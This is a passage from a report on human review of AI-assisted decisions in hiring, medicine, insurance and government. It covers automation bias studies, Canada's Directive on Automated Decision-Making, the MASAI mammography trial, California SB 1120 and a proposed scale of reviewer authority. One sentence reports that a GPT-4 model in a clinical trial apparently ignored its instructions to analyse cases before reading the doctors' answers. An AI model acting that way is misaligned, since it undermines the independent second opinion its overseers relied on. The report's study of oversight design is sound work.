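If 5% of outputs are wrong, *c* must be more than 19 times as large as *f*. If a better system cuts errors to 1%, *c* must be more than 99 times as large. The knee clinicians comfortably met the 19-fold threshold, rejecting about 67% of the wrong diagnoses and less than 1% of the right ones. The imaginary recruiter, who rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, meets neither threshold.

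This counts both kinds of mistake equally, but an employer need not. Fifty-seven unnecessary interviews may be worth holding to find 30 suitable people who would otherwise have been rejected. In a bail court, a false override can jail somebody who would have caused no trouble, which is much worse than an unnecessary interview.

Reviewers probably also pay less attention when errors are rare. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the cases after the first ten. Researchers need that many to obtain usable data, but a recruiter who has seen 200 sensible scores in a row has less reason to expect a bad one. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance supports this. Real reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did, though there will be fewer errors to catch. Cancer is also far rarer in real screening than in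 most experiments. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) treat this difference as a possible source of bias in itself. They tested radiologists on a set in which half of the women had cancer.

### Workload, effort and order

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. The system's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

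Less experienced people also seem to put in less effort when a tool offers an answer. In the knee experiment, the non-specialists' average time per scan fell from 16.1 seconds to 8.9, while the specialists' time barely changed. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI output affected the quality of their decisions.

Whether reviewers see the advice before or after making their own judgment also matters. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in just 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. People may be harder to sway once they have committed to an answer, which is one reason to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI output. But a low rate of change isn't necessarily a good sign, because the participants may have already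 agreed with the advice or ignored advice that would have helped.

Early experience with a tool can also have a lasting effect. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, while De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Two recruiters with the same training could therefore treat the same score differently because one of them started in a week when the tool kept making mistakes.

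### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments with doctors, the Joint Research Centre's study and the Dutch experiments all used artificial tasks. Nobody's treatment, job or benefit depended on the answer, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. They also had no queue of waiting cases and no manager who disliked overrides. These differences affect the results in opposite directions, so it would be rash to apply a figure such as 45.5% to a real hospital.

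The child-welfare, bail and hiring-manager studies used decisions from real work. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study of heart recordings that apparently did too. Clinicians in that study accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They caught a larger share of errors than reviewers in the mammography experiment did. In studies of real work, though, researchers usually cannot see what the person would have decided without the tool, and often never learn which decision was right.

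It is less clear how far results from older tools apply to language models. A risk score is just a number, while a language model gives fluent reasons, which could persuade a reviewer who would have questioned the number. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. However, a written summary is easier to check than a score.

The trials with ChatGPT are most informative about how doctors respond to plausible wrong advice, because the researchers planted the errors. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors would not necessarily recognise the remaining ones more easily, and might well find it harder if the obvious mistakes disappear first. These trials used short written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that appeared while the doctor was still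 talking to the patient, and also found signs of over-reliance.

Stronger models make it harder for a reviewer to add anything. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to a model that diagnosed better than they did hardly helped the doctors, perhaps because they distrusted it or did not know how to question it. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so the meta-analysis's warning about cases where the AI outperforms the person now applies to more kinds of work.

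### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Reviewers still need the power to override. Without it, the Allegheny workers could have noticed the wrong scores but not overridden them. The bail judges had the same power, but most of them made decisions worse when they used it. Giving them more authority would not have helped, and neither would a rule that rewarded frequent overrides.

The successful reviewers had relevant information that the system lacked or had got wrong, and the skill to use it. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which AI predictions helped professional radiologists on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. An organisation should therefore ask what a reviewer will know that the system does not. A reviewer with no extra information can still catch a garbled file or an obvious slip, but if she disagrees with a plausible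 output, she is doing little more than guessing.

The best and worst judges had similar years of experience, so seniority is a poor guide to who has the necessary skill. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone, because the same freedom improves some people's decisions and harms others'. In the hiring example, a recruiter who learns from the application that someone spent two years caring for a parent can correct a score that treats those years as missing experience. A colleague who rejects an applicant rated green because of a bad feeling about the address would do better to accept the score.

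## Choosing the reviewer's level of authority

Some reviewers correct an AI system's mistakes and others add their own, so it would be unwise to give every reviewer as much authority as possible. Reviewers also need different amounts of it. Someone who checks the wording of an interview invitation needs very little, while a caseworker who may send a man back to a country that persecuted him needs much more. A few governments and health services already tie review to the stakes, though they measure the stakes differently.

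### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making when software makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official make it. The current version dates from June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an official makes the final decision, and it covers scores and summaries that the official only reads. One of the guide's examples is an AI tool that screens CVs to choose candidates for interview.

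The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes an online questionnaire that the department fills in before launch. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the precaution points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage determines the system's impact level.

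| Impact level | Score | Who decides the case | Expert review of the system | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | Assistant deputy minister (2024 proposal) |
| II | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister (2024 proposal) |
| III | 51–75% | A person | At least one expert | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | At least two experts, with two independent reports | Treasury Board |

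An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, a deputy head runs a department, and the Treasury Board is a cabinet committee. The entries on approval come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal that preceded the current version. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required the same approvers at levels III and IV but no approval at levels I and II.

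Canada grades a system by its total points, which can hide a serious harm. The questions about impact and the type of decision are worth 60 of the 169 points. A system with full marks on both and none elsewhere would score 36%, which puts it at level II, where a person doesn't have to make the decision. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows why it is safer to let the worst factor set the grade.

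The deduction for precautions has a similar effect. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and belongs at level III. The deduction lowers its score to 45%, which puts it at level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision, although a wrong decision would hurt the applicant just as much. The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its system may therefore end up with a lower level.

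Canada's most useful idea is to separate the people who judge cases from the people who judge the system. At levels III and IV a person makes each final decision, but the table of requirements sets no rank for that person. The experts and senior approvers examine the system before it goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the expert review. It also warns against choosing reviewers who worked on the project, and against two departments reviewing each other's systems as a favour. At levels II and III several experts may combine their views in one report, but level IV requires at least two separate reports.

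The directive requires a human decision at the upper levels but does not address automation bias, a weakness Mabkhout (2026) points out in *Directive*, an article on Canadian administrative law. Departments also seem slow to comply. Mabkhout counts 32 published assessments, while the government's AI register lists more than 400 systems. Many of those systems may fall outside the directive or never have launched, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, a person harmed by a breach cannot sue under the directive itself, but a court may consider the breach when judging whether a decision was reasonable.

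### One radiologist or two

Canada sets one level for a whole system, but Swedish researchers in the MASAI trial varied the amount of review from one woman to the next. According to Lund University, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, and these specialists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the standard reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

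With AI support, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader.

Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. False positives did not rise significantly, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The final results, published in January 2026, added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which the radiologists may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives their rates as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without.

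*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this 12% difference may be due to chance. But the researchers had set out to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and they succeeded. The share of all cancers that screening found also rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so they were probably worth finding early.

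The trial does not show that one reader is as good as two, because it removed second readings and added marks to the images at the same time. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers than were missed for lack of a second reading.

The rule also makes human checking of the AI system depend on the system's own score. If the score is wrongly low, only one radiologist reads the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version of a scoring model, with the same version number as the one in the trial, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening but only 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings. Under the trial's rule, most women in the latter group would have had a single reader, though some of their cancers may not have been visible at the time.

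MASAI bases review on the probability of finding a cancer, not on how serious it would be to miss one, which is much the same for everybody. That works when extra readers are scarce and the cases that need them cluster at one end of the scale. An employer who copied the rule carelessly would send its highest-scoring applicants to two recruiters. But the applicants whom a wrong score harms are among the red ones, so the second reading should go to that group.

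*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result, so it could not influence their readings. If the AI score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This combination did better than two radiologists alone.

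### Denials reserved for clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120 (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, bases its review requirement on the type of decision. Health insurers use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The law bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

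The prohibition targets refusals. Applying the stricter rule there seems right, because a wrong refusal may leave the patient without treatment, which is worse than the insurer losing money on a wrong approval.

California's SB 1120 also selects reviewers by competence rather than rank. An insurer's medical director who trained as an eye surgeon is not the right person to assess a child's leukaemia treatment, however senior he is. But the law does not require a second clinician or set a minimum time per case, so a competent doctor could still sign the software's suggested refusals in bulk. This would breach his duty to consider each patient's circumstances, but someone would have to prove the breach.

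### A scale of four authority levels

The scale below is original to this report and combines elements of all three schemes. No law or standard prescribes it. Its levels grade what the reviewer may do without asking permission, unlike Canada's Roman-numeral levels, which grade a system's impact.

| Authority level | What the reviewer may do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and return | Fix errors and send the case back for another attempt | Minor steps that are easy to undo, or material that somebody else will check before deciding |
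| 2. Decide | Take a different decision from the AI output, with immediate effect | Decisions with significant effects on a person, such as a job rejection or a refused loan |
| 3. Two independent reviewers | Judge the case separately, and block the harmful outcome even if the other reviewer would allow it | Severe or irreversible harm, such as a refusal of asylum, especially if the person can hardly challenge it |
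| 4. Suspend | Decide or block cases, and also stop the system, wholly or in part | Any process in which one fault could harm many people |

Levels 1 to 3 concern the individual case, while level 4 adds power over the process. An organisation may therefore need several levels at once, held by different people. In the hiring example, a single rejection is graded moderate and a year of rejections is graded high, so each recruiter needs level 2 and somebody needs level 4.

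Level 3 works only if the organisation has decided which outcome is harmful. If the harmful outcome is rejecting a candidate, two recruiters must both agree before a rejection goes out. Letting either one veto an interview would create new rejections. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches follows the same logic.

In some decisions, every option can do harm. If two child-welfare workers disagree about whether to investigate a family, either choice may hurt the child. Breast screening has a milder version of this problem, because calling a healthy woman back for tests causes anxiety and sometimes leads to an unnecessary procedure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how many screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read each scan independently and can hold a consensus conference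 or bring in an arbiter. An organisation that makes this kind of decision should name the arbiter in advance.

### Why correcting and returning is not enough

Suppose the recruiter has only level 1. She notices that the score counted two years of caring for a parent as missing experience, writes a note and sends the application back. The system scores it again with the same settings, and it comes back red. She can send it back again, but she cannot invite the applicant. Unless a colleague with more authority steps in, the applicant will still be rejected, a few days later.

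Some employers would let her override the score with a manager's approval. This is better, but she can agree with the system in one click, whereas to disagree she has to write an explanation and wait for an answer. The manager also has to read the application for his approval to mean anything. The evidence on such rules is mixed. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County still departed from wrong scores when they needed a supervisor's approval, while some managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or forbade overrides.

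Data protection law also supports level 2. If the recruiter can only return the file, and nobody else examines it, the employer is probably making solely automated decisions. The EDPS says people often wrongly assume that the human operators of automated systems have the authority to decide.

Level 1 is enough for other work. The Home Office specialists who removed faulty interview summaries during the asylum pilot did not need the power to grant asylum, because a caseworker, who does need that power, still had to decide each claim.

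### One recruiter or two

The hiring example, in which all the figures are assumed, shows what a second reviewer can add. Of the 1,200 applicants marked red each month, 60 are suitable for the job. A recruiter with a catch rate of 30% reads all 1,200 applications and rescues 18 of the 60.

Now a colleague with the same catch rate also reads all 1,200, without seeing what the first recruiter concluded. The first recruiter missed 42 suitable people, and her colleague catches 30% of them, or about 13. Together they rescue about 31. Their joint catch rate is

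1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51

In a version that looks like less work, the colleague opens each file and sees that the first recruiter approved the rejection. He trusts her and reads less critically, so the pair reaches only 35% and rescues 21 people. At 1.5 minutes per application, the second review takes 30 hours either way.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | Rescued, out of 60 | Extra hours | Extra hours per additional person rescued |
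|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 30% | 18 | – | – |
| Two, independent | 51% | 31 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Two, and the second sees the first's approval | 35% | 21 | 30 | 10 |

Both pairs leave two signatures on every rejection, so an auditor who only counts signatures could not tell them apart, but the employer gets about 13 additional suitable candidates from one pair and three from the other.

Adding a second recruiter also increases the number of false overrides. If a recruiter mistakes 5% of the unsuitable red applicants for suitable ones, as assumed earlier, one recruiter would invite 57 of them and two independent recruiters about 111. The second recruiter therefore adds about 13 suitable people and 54 unsuitable ones, a slightly worse ratio than the first recruiter's. If an interview takes 45 minutes, interviewing the 54 unsuitable people takes about 40 hours, which is longer than the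 second reading itself.

Even the 51% is optimistic, because it assumes that the colleague is as likely to catch a mistake the first recruiter missed as any other. The two may well overlook the same things. Suppose 30 of the 60 suitable applicants explain their career break in a covering letter and the other 30 don't. Each recruiter catches 60% of those who explain it and none of the rest, which is still 30% overall. Working independently, the two together catch 84% of those who explain it and none of the rest, which is 42% of all 60, or about 25 people.

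Keeping the recruiters apart stops one from copying the other but does not give them different knowledge. A second reviewer from the department with the vacancy might add more than another recruiter with the same training, because she may recognise relevant experience that the score does not reflect and the recruiter does not value.

On these figures, using level 3 for every red application is hard to justify. The employer might do better to use the 30 hours to give one recruiter more time per application, or to correct the score. If a penalty for career breaks caused a third of the wrong rejections, removing it would prevent 20 of them a month. The first recruiter would have caught six of those anyway, but the other 14 are more than a second recruiter would catch in addition, even under the best assumptions.

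The calculation would be different for asylum refusals. A wrong refusal does so much more harm that an organisation could reasonably accept many more hours of review, and a good number of false overrides, for each additional mistake it catches.

### Does a more senior signatory help?

Organisations often apply a simpler rule and require a more senior signature when the stakes are higher. This has some merit, because a director can refuse to sign without fearing for her job and can find the money if the refusal causes a backlog. Staff may also prepare a file more carefully if they know she will read it.

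But she has much less time for each case. If a director sets aside two hours a month to sign the 1,200 red rejections in the example, she has six seconds for each. She also knows less about them. A senior official who signs an asylum refusal will usually see the caseworker's draft and perhaps the AI summary, but not the fifty-page transcript. If the summary left out the man's detention, the caseworker might have noticed, but the senior official almost certainly won't.

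Research gives little reason to expect that seniority makes up for this. Experience did not distinguish the best bail judges from the rest, and it only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Both studies were about experience rather than rank, so they are only indirect evidence. But high rank without relevant experience is unlikely to protect better than the experience itself.

Adding a more senior person's signature can even weaken the first review. The caseworker may take less care because she expects the director to catch any mistake, while the director signs because the caseworker has read the file. This is like the case where the second recruiter sees the first one's approval, except that the director has less time and is harder to contradict.

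Canada's directive uses seniority more sensibly. The higher a system's impact level, the more senior the official who approves its launch, after experts have examined it. That official has to weigh costs, legal risks and public reaction, and can take weeks to do so. Senior officials are well placed to do this, but not to judge 1,200 people they know nothing about.

If an organisation still wants a senior signature on its most serious cases, it can make the signature useful. The caseworker should record her conclusion first and keep the right to block a refusal even if her superior favours it. Her superior should receive the original evidence as well as her draft, and only as many cases as he can read. To count as an independent reviewer under level 3, he must also reach his own view before seeing hers.

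### When to escalate

A reviewer with level 2 should not have to escalate a case merely because she disagrees with the AI output, or she is back to asking for permission. She should escalate when the case needs something she does not have:

- The original evidence is missing, or she lacks the expertise to judge it, as when an asylum file turns on a medical report about old injuries.
- The stakes are higher than the organisation assumed. A routine benefits check becomes serious if the file shows that the claimant needs the money for medication.
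- Two independent reviewers disagree, and neither outcome is harmless.
- The mistake probably affects other people too.

A harmful decision has to wait while it is being escalated. If the software sends a rejection automatically after five days, an escalation that takes a week is useless to the applicant. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends that organisations define oversight separately for each system, even when two are technically similar, because their use and impact may differ. For critical decisions, it also recommends clear escalation paths and override procedures.

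Most of these cases can go to a specialist or an arbiter. A mistake that probably affects other people should go directly to whoever can suspend the system. The recruiter's manager is a poor choice, because he may be accountable for how quickly the team fills vacancies. If the recruiter reports that the score penalises career breaks, the person with level 4 authority can have somebody check all the red applications.

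Reports like hers also become more useful as they accumulate, because one override of a career-break score may be a matter of taste, while 30 in a month suggest a fault. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems.

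### Who must be able to stop the system

Organisations tend to specify who can start an AI system more clearly than who can stop it. The Canadian table of requirements names an approver for the launch, but neither the 2023 version nor the 2024 proposal names anyone who may suspend the system later. Mondaq's *AI Governance* reports that two Ontario regulators issued principles in January 2026 calling for organisations to shut down systems that produce unexpected or harmful results. That is the right instruction, but it achieves little until an organisation names someone with the authority to carry it out.

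The reviewer should be available whenever the system produces decisions. A panel that meets monthly is too slow for a tool that marks 1,200 people red between meetings. She should be able to act first and explain afterwards. Her pay and targets should not depend on how many files the system processes, and she must not need the vendor's consent to act. She also has to understand the system well enough to tell a fault from an unusual week. These conditions probably rule out the most senior executive, who is rarely available, and the product's manager, who would be stopping his own project.

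A temporary stop can be brief and partial. In the hiring example, the employer could hold back rejections of red applicants for three days and keep inviting green ones. If the alarm is false, about 120 people get their rejection three days late. If the fault is real, the employer can read the affected applications before anyone is wrongly rejected. Because a false alarm does so little harm, one person on duty should be able to order a short stop on fairly weak evidence.

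Restarting the tool should have a higher threshold than stopping it. By then there is time to gather evidence, and the people who depend on the tool will be pressing for its return. A small panel is better suited to this decision than to the original stop, if at least one member has no stake in the tool's output and can block the restart until someone shows that the fault is gone.

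## Giving reviewers the time, information and independence to disagree

Authority to override is of little use to a recruiter who has ninety seconds for each application, or who knows her manager will question every override. An employer that gives her this authority also has to organise her work so that she can use it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

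- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the courses open to her and follow it through, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

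Philosophers commonly treat the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. An employer can therefore use the list to identify what its reviewers lack, but must look elsewhere for a threshold.

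### Choices that change nothing

A reviewer's causal power depends mostly on her level of authority, but she can lose that power in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override that takes effect only after a rejection has been sent is also a pseudo-option.

Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions* describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. Loan officers there could not override an AI system's loan decisions but still had to justify them to customers. To help them, the system listed the rules behind a rejection in a few bullet points.

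Reviewers who lack power may also know less about what they review. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash. These findings are about feelings, not measured knowledge, but a recruiter who believes her review makes no difference has little reason to study the file.

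### Ninety seconds for each application

Time pressure mainly weakens epistemic access, because a reviewer cannot know what she has had no time to read. In the hiring example, if a proper reading takes six minutes, the assumed 2,400 applications a month would need 240 hours. If the employer has one recruiter with 60 hours a month for this work, she can spend an average of 1.5 minutes on each application.

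Assume also that she catches 30% of the wrong red ratings at this speed, and 70% when she reads the applications in full. Reading all 1,200 red applications in full takes 120 hours instead of 30. Of the 60 suitable people assumed to be among them, she finds 42 instead of 18.

Extra time: 1,200 × (6 − 1.5) minutes = 90 hours

Extra people rescued: 60 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 24

Cost: 90 ÷ 24 = 3.75 hours for each person

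If an hour of her time costs €40, the employer pays €150 for each suitable applicant it would otherwise have rejected. A second independent recruiter was cheaper, at 2.4 hours per additional person, but saved only 31 people from rejection even on optimistic assumptions. Full readings also raise the share of suitable applicants among those she invites. If she still mistakes 5% of the unsuitable applicants for suitable ones, 42 of her 99 overrides are right, compared with 18 of 75 before. All of this depends on the 70%, which an employer should measure before it pays for the extra hours.

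The employer could hire more staff. It would need four recruiters with 60 hours each to read every application properly, or two and a half to read only the red ones properly and skim the rest.

The employer could also reduce the number of cases, which helps if it has a good reason for removing the others. For instance, it could ask about a compulsory licence before people fill in the form, so that those without one do not apply. Simply reading fewer applications doesn't help much. If the recruiter read half of the red applications in full and ignored everything else, she would use all her 60 hours and rescue 21 people. If she skimmed all the red ones, she would rescue 18 in half the time.

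Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that picks out the applicants whom the AI system has obviously evaluated fairly and leaves the rest to the reviewer. This could save a lot of time, but the employer would need to know how often the tool is wrong, because nobody would read the files it cleared. Inviting all 400 green applicants without a review would be safer, since the interviews would expose most mistakes. It would also free ten hours, enough to read about 133 red applications in full instead of skimming them, and so rescue two or three more people.

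Finally, the employer could stop claiming that a recruiter reviews every application. It would tell applicants that software rejects many of them and let them ask for a person to review the decision. British law usually allows this, but EU law allows it only in exceptional cases. Handling the requests could also take staff many hours if applicants use the offer.

Nobody outside can see how long a review took, which makes it tempting to keep both the claim and the 60 hours. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal documents that showed review times at Cigna, an American health insurer. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked whether the tests and procedures on each claim were ones the insurer accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2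 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours if each claim had taken six minutes. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. But the patient may still receive the bill. The doctor's signature adds something only if mismatched codes don't settle whether to deny a claim, and in that case 1.2 seconds is far too short to decide. If the codes do settle it, Cigna could say openly that software denies these claims.

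Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue. The ruling decided which claims the patients could pursue, so it did not establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed anyone's file.

### Source material, confidence and written reasons

More time helps only if the recruiter has something useful to read. Designers usually give her the source material, the system's confidence score or an explanation of its output.

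The source material is the most valuable information because it can contradict the AI output, as it did for the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County. But a reviewer will use it only if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out unaided. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source passage would make checking much easier for the asylum caseworker. To find omissions, she would still have to read at least the parts of the transcript that the summary does not cite, which the software could highlight.

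Showing reviewers the AI's confidence has had mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw information about uncertainty than when they saw only a prediction. In the knee-scan experiment, however, the AI misled clinicians most often in a range where the screen showed low confidence. The confidence figure also comes from the same system as the score, so it can repeat the same error. A hiring tool that treats career breaks as missing experience may report high confidence that a carer is unsuitable.

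An employer may get more out of an AI's confidence by using it to decide which cases need a person. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult visual puzzles together with the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer, and 60.5% of their answers were right. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its probability was clearly higher than the next one's, with the person deciding the rest. This rule would have corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, 31.2% instead of 37.5%, but it would have done better overall because people would have had fewer chances to reject right answers.

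In a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, adding written rationales to AI recommendations increased reviewers' agreement with the AI but led to no better decisions than the recommendations alone. Such rationales are popular because they seem to let reviewers follow the system's thinking. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, producing 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and others saw a recommendation with a rationale. Those with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both kinds of AI help improved the decisions.

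Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* makes the stronger claim that explanations may lead to worse decisions than a recommendation alone. In hiring, the equivalent would be a fluent paragraph about why an unusual career does not fit the job. Experience may not protect reviewers, since *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on this research, found that rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

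Marusich and colleagues got a similar result with 320 people, who predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. People followed the AI more often when the AI added a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Making the explanation extremely persuasive did not increase agreement further.

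Cohen and colleagues, however, found a task in which written reasons clearly helped. They gave 80 people verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, 60% of which were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
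| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own reasons helped people agree with its right answers and catch its mistakes more often. On the visual puzzles, however, they had no significant effect on either. In a separate test with such puzzles, they made people more confident but no more accurate. The most likely explanation for the difference is that readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but cannot easily check a description of a visual pattern. Even with the best support, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

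This suggests judging a hiring tool's reasons by whether the recruiter can check them. "Two years without employment, counted as missing experience" is useful because she can look at those two years and see that the applicant was caring for a parent. She has no way to check "Limited commitment to the profession", but may well be persuaded by it. An employer that cannot get checkable reasons would probably do better to show only the application and the score.

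### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has seen a red label tends to notice evidence that fits it, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of epistemic access. One remedy is to have her decide before seeing the label. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. For each picture of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, made suggestions and explained them. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

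When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs only partly offset the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions. The designs made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which includes the questions where the AI was right.

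Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, although their experiment is often cited in favour of deciding first, so a 30-second delay may work as well. People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. On some measures, the designs mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy mental effort, and an employer can hardly assume that all its recruiters do.

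Studies with language models have not clearly replicated the result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that may be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better. But the AI alone did at least as well as either group, so the trial mostly shows that delaying good advice has little benefit, and it does not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

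The doctors who decided before seeing the model's answer pasted their own answers into the same conversation as the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but transcripts suggested that it did not. An organisation that wants two separate opinions should therefore withhold the reviewer's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

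Committing to an answer before seeing advice also does not ensure that people use the advice well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants were right 46.1% of the time once they had a language model's advice. They would have been right 62.1% of the time if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the model had it.

Forcing people to examine the AI's assumptions may work better for long outputs. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Participants wrongly thought that "what if" questions helped them more. Combining the two kinds of question seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm.

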